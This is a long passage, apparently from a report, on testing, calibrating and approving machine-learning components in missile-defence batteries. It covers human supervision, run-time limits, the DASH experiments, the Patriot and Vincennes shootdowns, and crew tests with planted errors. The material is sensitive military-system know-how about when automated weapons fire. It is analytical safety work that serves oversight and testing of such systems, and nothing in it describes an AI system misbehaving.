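Testing every combination of conditions soon requires a very large number of tracks. With four factors, such as weather, traffic, aircraft type and jamming, each at three levels, there are 81 combinations. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1% in each takes 300 error-free tracks, or 24,300 in all. Testers can instead choose nine combinations that together include every pair of levels from different factors, which takes 2,700 tracks. These tests should reveal an error that occurs only when rain and jamming are both present, but could miss one that also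 requires a particular aircraft type.

A learned weapon-assignment planner, which decides which launcher fires at which missile, is harder to score because several plans may be acceptable. For small attacks, an ordinary program can try every plan, so testers can see how far the learned plan falls short of the best one. Eight missiles and four launchers, for example, give 65,536 ways to assign one launcher to each missile. With 30 missiles there are more than a billion billion ways, too many to try, so testers can only compare the planner with other imperfect methods. They can still check that every plan obeys firm constraints, such as never assigning an empty launcher.

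### Measuring calibration

The battery fires when a track's probability of being hostile exceeds a threshold, so the network's scores have to be accurate probabilities: about 95% of the tracks it scores at 95% should be hostile. Suppose the government considers a wrongful shot ten times worse than a missed missile, which sets the threshold at 91%. The network scores 100 tracks at 95%, but only 80 of them are missiles. In the table, a missed missile counts as 1 and a wrongful shot as 10.

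| | If the 95% were accurate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles among the 100 tracks | 95 | 80 |
| Friendly aircraft among them | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of firing at all of them | 50 | 200 |
| Cost of holding fire on all of them | 95 | 80 |

The battery fires at all 100, because 0.95 exceeds 0.91. It hits 20 friendly aircraft when the government had accepted about 5, and firing does two and a half times as much harm as holding fire would have. This happens even though every component follows its instructions. At a threshold of 0.09, the same miscalibration would change nothing, because 80% and 95% are both above it. Assessors should therefore look hardest at errors that move a track across the threshold in use.

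A change in traffic can cause this by itself. A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that the track is hostile, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the battery moves to a base with 4.75 times as many friendly tracks per missile as in the calibration data, tracks that should have scored 95% should now score 80%.

Larger shifts in the proportion of missiles have extreme effects. If half the calibration tracks were missiles, a track with a 95% chance of being a missile in that data would have only about a 0.5% chance at the example base, where there are 4,000 friendly tracks per missile. To justify a shot at the 0.91 threshold, the track would have to score 99.9975% on the half-and-half data. Verifying that score would take about 120,000 tracks that received it, none of them friendly aircraft.

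Engineers can correct the scores by replacing each one with the share of tracks with that score that proved hostile, adjusted for the expected traffic. They then need fresh tracks to check the correction. To show that the hostile share of tracks scored at 95% exceeds the 0.91 threshold, they need about 200 such tracks, of which no more than 10 are friendly. Testers also have to repeat this check for each condition, because a network can be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident in heavy rain.

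### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A network trained only on jets and missiles will still give a score to a weather balloon, and the score may be high. Good calibration on familiar tracks does not prevent this, so many designs add a separate check on whether an input resembles the training data. A simple version measures how far each new track is from the nearest training tracks and flags any that are farther away than, say, 99% of ordinary tracks.

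To test the check, developers can leave one missile type or one kind of weather out of the training data and see whether the system flags it. Testers should report both the share of unfamiliar tracks the system flags and the share of familiar tracks it flags wrongly. With the 99% setting, the example base would get about four wrong flags a day, which a crew could investigate. A setting that flagged 10% of familiar tracks would produce 40 a day, and the crew would probably start ignoring them.

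A flag alone can't settle what the battery should do, because a friendly jet with a damaged wing and a new type of missile may both be far from anything in the training data, yet they need opposite responses. If there is time, a person can respond to the flag by looking for other information. Otherwise, the programme's rule for failed inputs has to cover unfamiliar ones too. The leave-out test also covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input that somebody thought to leave out.

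### Repeating the checks after retraining

Correcting one written rule may leave the other rules unchanged, but retraining a network adjusts many weights at once. A network that learns to recognise a new drone may therefore start to mislabel helicopters.

A lower average error rate can hide new errors. Suppose the old network made 10 errors on 10,000 test tracks and the retrained one makes only 8, but 6 of those are on tracks that the old network got right. Some of what the crew knew about where the software fails is now out of date. Testers should list every track that changed from right to wrong and look for a pattern.

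Much of the evidence can be recovered quickly. The 1.46 million friendly tracks from silent running are recordings, and engineers can run a new network on them in far less than a year. This works only if the developers have never trained on those recordings. The recordings also become a weaker test with repeated use, because a team that tries 50 versions and keeps the best one has in effect fitted the network to the test. An independent group should hold the recordings and limit the number of attempts. Hardware tests and some live shots have to be repeated on real equipment.

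A new version of the radar software should trigger the same checks even if the network itself is unchanged, because the new software changes the network's inputs. The battery's network also should not keep learning in service, because its weights could then change between one watch and the next.

### Run-time limits

Testing leaves some errors undiscovered, so designers can surround a learned component with simple rules that limit what it may command. The rules are ordinary code, short enough for engineers to analyse completely. Here are three for the example battery in automatic mode:

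| Rule | What it prevents | When it blocks a needed shot |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire without consent at a track slower than 150 metres per second | Shots at aircraft on their landing approach | Slow attack drones arrive faster than the operator can judge them |
| Launch no more than four interceptors a minute without consent | A fault that empties the launchers | Eight real missiles arrive together |
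| Do not fire without consent at a track flagged as unfamiliar | Shots based on a meaningless score | The threat is a new type of missile |

The first rule often does little harm, because slow threats leave time for a person to decide. Against a drone flying at 50 metres per second, the operator has about 478 seconds. But a small drone is hard to see on radar. If the battery first detects it at 8 km, the operator has only 38 seconds, and eight drones together leave less than 5 seconds each. The operator will probably not get to all of them, and the rule will stop the battery from firing at the rest.

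All three rules can only prevent shots, so they guard against false engagements but make missed ones more likely. A designer can add a rule that requires a shot, for instance that the battery will engage any track on a ballistic path towards the base even if the network classifies it as friendly. That rule again relies on a broad written definition, which a friendly aircraft might fit.

A limit also needs reliable data. If the radar gives the wrong speed, the network and the speed rule will both be wrong. A rule that protected aircraft in the Tehran airport's departure corridor would not have saved flight 752 if the rule had used positions from the same misaligned radar. The strongest limits take their data from a separate source, such as the airfield's own radar.

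### Two frameworks for learned components

Nagy and Sivapragasam, engineers at two Navy weapons centres, propose a way to fit machine learning into the level-of-rigour system. The Naval Postgraduate School published their paper with a note that the views are not official. They judge that the rating method carries over unchanged to learned functions, but the code-level tests for index 1 do not.

They make six recommendations. The first is to score each function to decide whether it needs special treatment. A function gets one point if the developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they built it from only a sample of the cases it could meet. Any function with at least one point needs special treatment. Under the second and third recommendations, the developers should justify using machine learning, and then justify giving it autonomy by documenting whether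 a person or conventional technology could act as a check. The last three add a table for analysing hazards in each subsystem, with questions about corrupted inputs and how the developers gathered the training data.

The questions are useful. Nagy and Sivapragasam's central advice is that designers lower the software's autonomy until it reaches control category 3, which removes the impossible code tests from the list but adds nothing to what anyone knows about the network. This works only if the added check is independent, and an operator's approval often isn't. A run-time limit with its own data source is a better candidate.

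The proposal had not been tested much. Nagy and Sivapragasam tried it on an invented system in which two robots deliver dangerous packages and must not hand them to the wrong person. They had finished designing the system's learned functions but were still building them.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, cover the whole life of a system. Most of the team worked in the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Their process has three phases:

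1. **Prepare.** The developers describe the system and its scope, state the claims that it must satisfy, and agree what evidence would support them.
2. **Establish.** They test, fix and retest until the people responsible accept the assurance case.
3. **Maintain.** They monitor the fielded system, treat retraining as a change that someone must control, and reassess at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

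Kapusta and colleagues also explain how separate reviews can miss a weakness. A cybersecurity team might look for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks the mechanical parts, and neither asks whether an opponent could mislead the network with altered sensor data. Someone assuring the battery should have one independent team try to cause errors in the sensors, the network and the launcher together.

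The framework deliberately leaves each programme to decide how much performance is enough and which methods to use, and its designers acknowledge that practical use would need more detail. A programme could follow all three phases whether its false-call rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The framework would help an assessor find where in the assurance case somebody accepted that rate.

### Agents in command and control

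A network that labels tracks gives one output for each input, whereas an AI agent pursues a goal in several steps, choosing which databases to search, which tools to use and sometimes which other agents to instruct. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

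In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing methods could fulfil such promises. They collected 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. For example, testers assume that they know the inputs in advance, but an agent chooses its own sources. Testers also assume that a system stays the same until somebody changes it, even though an agent with memory carries its earlier conclusions into the next watch.

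One of their scenarios shows why sampling gets harder. An agent proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups similar outputs would put both in the same group and might check only the harmless one.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim that an agent is safe to field. They propose ten narrower claims, covering such things as limits on the mission, judging the whole sequence of steps as well as the result, enforceable run-time constraints, and measuring how much behaviour varies between identical runs. Some evidence would have to come from use in service, with an expiry date and a named person responsible for what remains unknown.

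Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and did not try the proposals on a military system. They inferred most of the difficulties from the properties of agents and the wording of test methods, and classified programmes may already have answers to some of them. The analysis excludes rule-based software and classical machine learning, so it applies to a planning agent above the example battery but not directly to the battery's classifier. It also does not cover whether a human supervisor can control an agent. Even so, the advice to make narrow claims suits any learned component, and adding expiry dates to the battery's envelope would be sensible.

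### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI tools for battle management with real crews in a series called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each event, software teams spend a week or two building tools for one part of the job, and crews work through simulated problems with and without the tools. The table shows the first three experiments and a larger one that followed.

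| Experiment | Task | Speed | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | Average decision time fell sevenfold | "On par with human error" |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with humans; one tool 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce plans of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97% valid; people 48% |
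| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons and produce plans, in sequence | Faster, by early indications | None, with analysis still under way |

Most of these figures come from the organisations that ran the experiments. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports the results of the first experiment, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports those of the third. An Air Force public affairs writer wrote both articles, and neither gives the number of plans used to calculate the error rates.

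DASH 2 is the closest to missile defence because its tools matched weapons to targets, as a weapon-assignment planner does. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that a single adjustment would have raised the share of one tool's solutions that were valid from 70% to more than 90%. The department doesn't specify whether the tools had learned from data or followed written rules.

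Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was less enthusiastic about DASH 2. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and had subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The AI's accuracy could still be "on par" with people's if their plans also had plenty of faults.

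The 97% result for DASH 3 needs several qualifications, most of which the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The problems were deliberately outside the crews' normal training. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could use them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and producing plans is only one of the 13 steps needed to reach a plan that a unit can carry out.

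Picking the best of six tools also inflates the result. Suppose each tool's plans were valid 90% of the time in the long run, and each tool produced 30 plans. The best of the six would score about 96% on average by luck alone.

The experiments didn't test whether software can safely decide to fire. They scored plans, and a person could reject a bad plan before anything happened. The published results don't include how often friendly aircraft were labelled hostile. An error rate of 3% may be excellent for a planning aid, but a classifier that mislabelled 3% of friendly tracks would make 120 errors for every missile at the example base.

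MASH came closer to the full sequence because its tools also identified and categorised objects. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reported that different companies built the three tools in each chain. Errors can build up along such a chain. If each tool is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 91% of the time. These results matter for operations because the programme intends to move successful tools onto the classified networks that crews use, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

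A captain who took part in MASH told the Air Force that his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that they completed five or six in that time with the tool. That is about ten minutes each, including any time spent looking for the subtle errors that Claude described.

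## Checking that the human supervisor can intervene

A planner with ten minutes can look for a subtle error and reject the plan, but the example battery's operator may have only seconds. If designers count on the operator to catch the classifier's mistakes, they are treating the operator as one of the system's safeguards, and testers have to measure how often that safeguard fails.

Tests of the US Army's Patriot system had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, and the Army assumed that operators would make up for it. The Army never tested that assumption, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, and the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 showed that it was wrong.

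### What a person needs in order to intervene

For real human control, Bode and Watts require the operator to understand the situation, understand how the software picks its targets, and be able to question the system's choices. They add that the operator must be able to abort. A list of five needs is more useful for a test plan, because an operator can fail for lack of any one of them.

| Need | How it can be missing | What to test |
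|---|---|---|
| Time | Eight missiles arrive together | How long ordinary crews take to decide at peak load |
| Independent information | Everything on the screen comes from the same faulty track | Whether crews find a source that contradicts a wrong label |
| Understanding | Nobody has told the crew which aircraft the software mistakes for missiles | Whether crews can predict what the system will do next |
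| Authority | Only a distant headquarters may order "hold fire" | How long the order takes to reach the launcher |
| A working stop control | The abort command travels over a failing radio link | How late in the engagement the control still works |

The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 shows how a stop control can fail when its user misunderstands it. Hawley writes that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. When a false missile track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries under him were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired.

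The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get it, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. Wrongful shots stopped because the operators no longer had the authority to fire.

Even a good stop control needs someone to use it. TWZ reports that crew members on USS Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

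### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help with operators' attention. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn on what became the Patriot Vigilance project. They read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people at Fort Bliss, and watched crews train and operate. Vane wanted an explanation of how the air defence branch had reached the point where accidents like the shootdowns were almost inevitable, not another minute-by-minute account of them. The team therefore traced the causes back through training and testing to the original design.

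Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the 2003 war, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the long-run rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The figure also covers only the times a battery fired, so it excludes any cases where the software mislabelled an aircraft but nobody acted on it.

The team called the first cause "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated functions and left the operators to handle whatever the software could not. Designers and testers paid little attention to what that job was, whether a person could do it, how to train for it, or how reliable the software and crew would be together.

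The known classification faults made supervision harder. Developers did not fully correct them in later software, and information about them was not passed on to operator training, tactics or unit procedures. Crews therefore supervised the software without knowing when it was likely to be wrong. They practised set routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley's team put little of the blame on the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do.

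In October 2004 the team made two recommendations:

1. Re-examine the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command, so that soldiers and not the software make the final decision to fire.
2. Develop more expert crews and command teams.

An investigation that starts from a known accident can make almost any earlier decision look like a cause. Hawley partly answers this objection because he had warned about the same problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns. An officer who had helped to investigate them told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Such a warning is better evidence than hindsight, although we do not know how many other warnings from that period proved wrong.

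### What later tests found

The Army developed new Patriot software, PDB-6, to correct many of the faults behind the shootdowns. Crews trained for its operational test until the summer of 2006. The test also included a larger control centre at battalion headquarters, because the branch no longer thought two people in a van should conduct engagements alone.

Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The software dropped tracks or matched them wrongly, and units lost their network connections. The crews had not met their performance goals before the test, so it is hard to separate the software's weaknesses from the crews' own. Army evaluators concluded that PDB-6 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. The formal request to release the software mostly left these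 problems out.

*Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal, quotes a similar finding by the Pentagon's test director, J. Michael Gilmore, after a later Patriot test. Hawley's team had by then got good results from a trial course that used deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on difficult cases with expert coaching. The Army made more training equipment available to units but did little to reorganise the training itself.

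By 2017 trainees were learning how to question the software's labels, and their courses included incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script. He gives no counts, so it is unclear whether they had become rarer. Most of the public evidence on Patriot's crews also comes from him and his team, although Gilmore and the Defense Science Board agreed with them that better training was needed.

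### Patriot compared with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis can do much the same things as the US Army's Patriot, but the two services have run them differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two approaches.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | A single mode | Three functions that the crew can switch on separately: radio challenges in a chosen area, identification, and removal of false tracks |
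| Automatic firing | Available; a person can halt it | Available; a person can halt it |
| Official preference | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine and training favour human decisions |
| Staffing | Two people in a battery's control van in 2003 | Several qualified sailors identify each track |
| Attitude in training | React quickly and trust the system | Expect equipment such as IFF to fail |

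Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can lead to automation bias even when the machines are similar. They note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved firing at a misidentified track.

The comparison supports their claim but cannot prove it. A warship has a larger crew than a battery and does a different job, and the study compares individual accidents, not accident rates. The Navy's approach also has a weak point. A 1991 training manual warns crews that IFF may be faulty and advises them to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual tells them to "assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that instruction would treat a friendly jet with a dead transponder as an enemy, just as a crude automatic rule would.

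### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed it for publication. The Department of Defense published it as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

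The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's military also used. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. The aircraft flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. Captain Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

Aegis recorded the flight accurately but could not tell aircraft types apart, so people had to make that judgement. Two pieces of information were wrong by the time they reached the captain.

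The first was the IFF reply, which an operator reported as a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had set the equipment to listen at the distance of the airfield, and somebody had to adjust that distance by hand as the aircraft moved. Crowe thought the ship might have picked up another aircraft's reply.

The second was the altitude. The captain received correct figures until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then wrongly reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. It was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Three others in the control room also believed it was descending, though perhaps not independently. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first wrong report and the decision to fire.

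The inquiry could not explain the altitude error, but Bode and Watts attribute it to the way Aegis displayed information. The system had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen accurate data for the descending jet instead of the airliner.

The Aegis ship held data from which a calm crew could have worked out that the aircraft was civilian. The frigate USS Sides, which did not have Aegis, received the same data over a link, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis itself correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe says nobody had ever claimed the system could identify types of aircraft.

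Crowe argued that neither error had decided the outcome. He wrote that an attacker could use a civilian code and could still attack from 13,000 feet. He found the captain's decision reasonable and held Iran mainly responsible. But Crowe was not a detached reviewer, because soon after the shootdown he had announced that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found both statements false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The decision on the Sides also makes it harder to accept that firing was the only prudent choice.

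Crowe recommended that the main screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that the displays separate vital information from the rest. He also wanted senior officers to confirm any report that changed their understanding of the situation just before firing. Officials also announced psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

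A test of supervisors has to check whether they trust a wrong label, as the Patriot crews did, and whether they misread data that are largely right, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

### Experiments on automation bias

People who rely too much on automation can miss a problem because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission) or follow its wrong advice (an error of commission).

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people catch an automated aid's mistakes. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, some with an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Many aid users also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

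Ericka Rovira and colleagues used a task closer to weapon assignment in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people matched firing units to targets with help from software that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. They decided faster when the software was right and less accurately when it was wrong. At 80% reliability, the software's errors reduced accuracy more when it recommended a choice than when it only organised the information.

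In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from software or a person. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

None of these people had trained on an air-defence console, and none were under missile attack. Training could make a real crew better at spotting errors, but Patriot crews learned in training to trust the software. Experience does not remove the problem either. In 2001, Mosier and colleagues tested professional airline pilots in a simulator and found that automation bias persisted when they worked in crews of two. Neither training about the bias nor prompts to check the automation had a measurable effect.

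The experiments give good reason to expect that supervisors will miss some errors, but they cannot be used to predict the miss rate for a particular battery, because that rate depends on the software, the displays, the traffic and the crew's habits.

### What a supervisor is worth to the example battery

For each real missile, the example battery's software makes, on average, four false hostile calls and 0.99 correct ones. Suppose an operator must approve each shot and refuses some of them.

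| False calls the operator catches | Wrongful shots per missile | Share of shots that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 71% |

The table is for an operator who never refuses to fire at a real missile. An operator who caught 90% of false calls but also refused one real missile in ten would let through about 11% of arriving missiles instead of 1%. The share of correct shots would fall only from 71% to 69%, so anyone who checked only that figure would miss most of the damage.

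Whether the operator does more good than harm depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrongful shot, and on how many friendly tracks there are per missile. Catching 90% of the false calls prevents 3.6 wrongful shots per missile. If a miss is ten times worse than a wrongful shot, this does as much good as preventing 0.36 misses. The software makes 0.99 correct calls per missile, so the operator is worth having as long as they refuse fewer than 0.36 ÷ 0.99 = 36% of them. In a heavy attack with 40 friendly tracks per missile, the software makes only 0.04 false calls per missile, and the limit falls to 0.36%.

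| Judgement about the costs | Highest tolerable refusal rate, ordinary traffic | Highest tolerable refusal rate, heavy attack |
|---|---|---|
| A miss is ten times worse | 36% | 0.36% |
| The errors are equally bad | Any | 3.6% |
| A false engagement is ten times worse | Any | 36% |

Cells marked "Any" are cases where the battery should not fire on the software's label alone, so even an operator who refused every shot would reduce the harm. In the top right cell, an operator who refuses to fire at one real missile in 100 does more harm than good. This is the reason for switching to automatic mode in a heavy attack, but it depends on a judgement about how to weigh the harms that some governments would reject.

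The operator's catch rate, like the classifier's error rate, has to be broken down by type of aircraft. Suppose two of the four false calls involve aircraft with silent transponders, and the operator catches 20% of those but 90% of the others. The overall catch rate is then 55%, and about 35% of shots are correct.

### A test with planted errors

Testers can measure both rates by giving crews tracks whose true identity only the testers know. The crews use their normal consoles, with the launchers physically disconnected, and do not know which tracks carry a wrong label. The set should include:

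- a friendly jet labelled hostile, when a call to the control tower would reveal the mistake
- the same jet when no outside source is available
- a missile labelled friendly
- a missile correctly labelled hostile but flying an unusual path
- a friendly jet on a screen that shows old IFF replies.

If crews catch the error only when they can call the tower, they need better information, and more training is unlikely to help. Evaluators should count a decision made after the last useful moment to fire as a refusal to fire.

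The mix of tracks in a test affects its result. Crews may get used to refusing at the example base, where four out of five hostile labels are false, and to approving in the heavy attack, where 96% are correct. Testers should run both mixes and also switch between them without warning.

Some of the planted errors should come late in a long, quiet shift. With 400 friendly tracks a day and one missile every ten days, the software labels a track hostile about once every two days, so most 12-hour shifts pass without a hostile label. A test that presents 20 hostile labels in an hour measures how well a crew judges tracks when it is already alert.

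If crews catch all 30 of 30 planted errors, testers can claim by the rule of three that crews miss no more than 10%. Because decisions by the same crew are correlated, testers need several crews. If 15 crews face six errors each and the correlation within a crew is 0.2, the earlier correction reduces the 90 errors to about 45 independent ones. If the crews miss none, the upper limit on their miss rate is 6.7%. Showing that crews refuse no more than 0.36% of real missiles would take about 825 independent missile tracks with no refusals, so few programmes could prove that a supervisor is worth keeping in the hardest case.

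The test crews should have the same training as the units that will use the system. Crews with less training make the software look worse than it is, which may have happened with PDB-6, and specially coached crews make the supervisor look better. After 2003 the Defense Science Board asked for Patriot training with "unbriefed surprises". These also work for testing, provided the crews have not already seen the test scenarios in training.

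As with an advisory tool, testers should hide the software's labels in some runs. If a crew spots more friendly aircraft without the labels, the labels are making the crew's judgement worse.

### Design choices that help

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend that a system wait for a person's consent unless there is almost no time. They argue that having to consent keeps a person more engaged than being able to object. Both work for a human factors company, and their paper offers professional opinion without experimental data. The Army made a similar change to Patriot with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires explicit consent before the system engages a track. The feature replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby, according to Armed Forces Journal.

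Cowen and Williams also want the screen to show the steps behind a recommendation, so that the operator can challenge individual steps. Rovira's results support this. For the example battery, the display could list the track's speed, height and IFF history beside the label, and show how old each reading is. An explanation written by AI is less helpful because it can hide the real reason for the output, as LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025) warns.

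Past accidents suggest some simpler features. An arrow can show whether an aircraft is climbing, and a track should keep the same number for as long as it exists. The console should show what the next command will do. If the Patriot officer's screen had shown that readying the launchers would fire a missile, he might not have given the order.

Designers can divide the automation into parts, as Aegis does, so that a crew that distrusts one function can switch it off and leave the others on. They can also make the software alert the crew when it is compensating for a fault. Cowen and Williams warn that software that compensates silently may fail suddenly, with nobody ready to take over.

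Even with good displays, operators need experience. Hawley says that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, while the Army's personnel system often moves them on sooner. Keeping them longer costs money and may hurt their careers. Extra information on the display takes time to read, and an operator with six seconds may do better with less. Each change to the display therefore needs to be tested with another round of planted errors.

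### Whether human control of air defence is real

Bode and Watts argue that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and that in some situations human control has become meaningless. They worry that governments now see this as normal and will accept it in other weapons. They want international law to require their three conditions for each targeting decision. Hawley gives them some support. In his experience, officials claim to have "positive human control" of a weapon when they have little more than "a warm body" at the console.

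Others think that people control such a weapon by setting its limits in advance. A commander deciding where the battery may fire, at what kinds of track and for how long can take hours and ask for advice. When the window for intervening is six seconds, that is probably better control than an operator could exercise in the moment. Bode and Watts accept that such limits matter, but they think the person at the moment of use is decisive. Their objection is reasonable, because limits only cover situations that somebody foresaw. Patriot's rule for identifying missiles was a limit set in advance, and a Tornado jet coming in to land matched it.

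Another objection is that a hurried person adds mistakes, as happened on the Vincennes. Hawley himself thinks a saturation attack by ballistic missiles requires a high level of automation, because operators who supervised each shot too closely could be overwhelmed.

The time available for a decision settles part of the dispute. The battery's operator can meet all of Bode and Watts's conditions with 78 seconds, one track and a telephone line to the tower, but nobody could meet them with six seconds and eight tracks. In the second case, their proposed law, applied strictly, would forbid the battery to fire and leave the people at the base without its protection. A government that rejects that result should say openly that the battery is automatic in those conditions and justify the limits it has set.

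Claiming that a person is in control when they are not also puts the blame in the wrong place. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair. The officer had acted as the Army trained him to, and Hawley has never believed that the crew knew for certain they had fired at an aircraft.

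## Approving the system and keeping the approval valid

Even if the example battery tests well, someone must weigh all the evidence, decide what it may do, and accept responsibility for the remaining risk before the battery enters service. The approval covers only the system and conditions it describes, so someone must also notice when either changes.

### An assurance case for the example battery

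Suppose the government considers a wrongful shot ten times worse than a missed missile, which sets the firing threshold at 91%. The top claim of the assurance case could then be that the battery can defend the air base in automatic mode, within its operating envelope and conditions of use, at a risk to friendly aircraft that the government has accepted. Four claims support this top claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubts left open |
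|---|---|---|
| When the software labels a track hostile, it is right often enough to justify a shot | A year of silent running at ten bases, 300 planned flights by friendly aircraft, 1,000 simulated missiles, replays of real attacks | The friendly traffic was peacetime traffic, and an enemy's newest missiles may not resemble the simulated ones |
| The battery fires only when every condition for firing is met, from the right launcher and in time | Interlock tests, corrupted and delayed messages, slowest response times, ten live shots | Code analysis can't explain the neural network, and ten shots are too few to establish a success rate |
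| Where the case relies on the crew to stop a wrongful shot, they can do it | The time budget, and planted-error tests with 15 crews | Crews may be less alert on an ordinary night than in a test |
| The unit will notice when conditions leave the operating envelope, and will restrict the battery | Status displays, daily equipment checks, drills in changing mode | Nobody measures every condition, and the monitoring has no track record yet |

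A reviewer should check whether each of the four claims is true and whether they are enough together. Here they aren't enough, because none of them covers debris. The battery could satisfy all four and still drop fragments on a nearby town with every correct shot. The case needs a fifth claim about debris, or a condition that keeps interceptions away from the town.

The first claim also depends on the mix of traffic, because the figure of at least 92% correct hostile labels assumes one missile for every 4,000 friendly tracks. In a month with no missiles, every hostile label is false. The base has 146,000 friendly tracks a year, so at the tested limit of 20 false calls per million, a battery left in automatic mode all year could fire at as many as three friendly aircraft (146,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2.9). The evidence therefore doesn't support automatic mode as the normal setting, though it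 may support using it during an attack.

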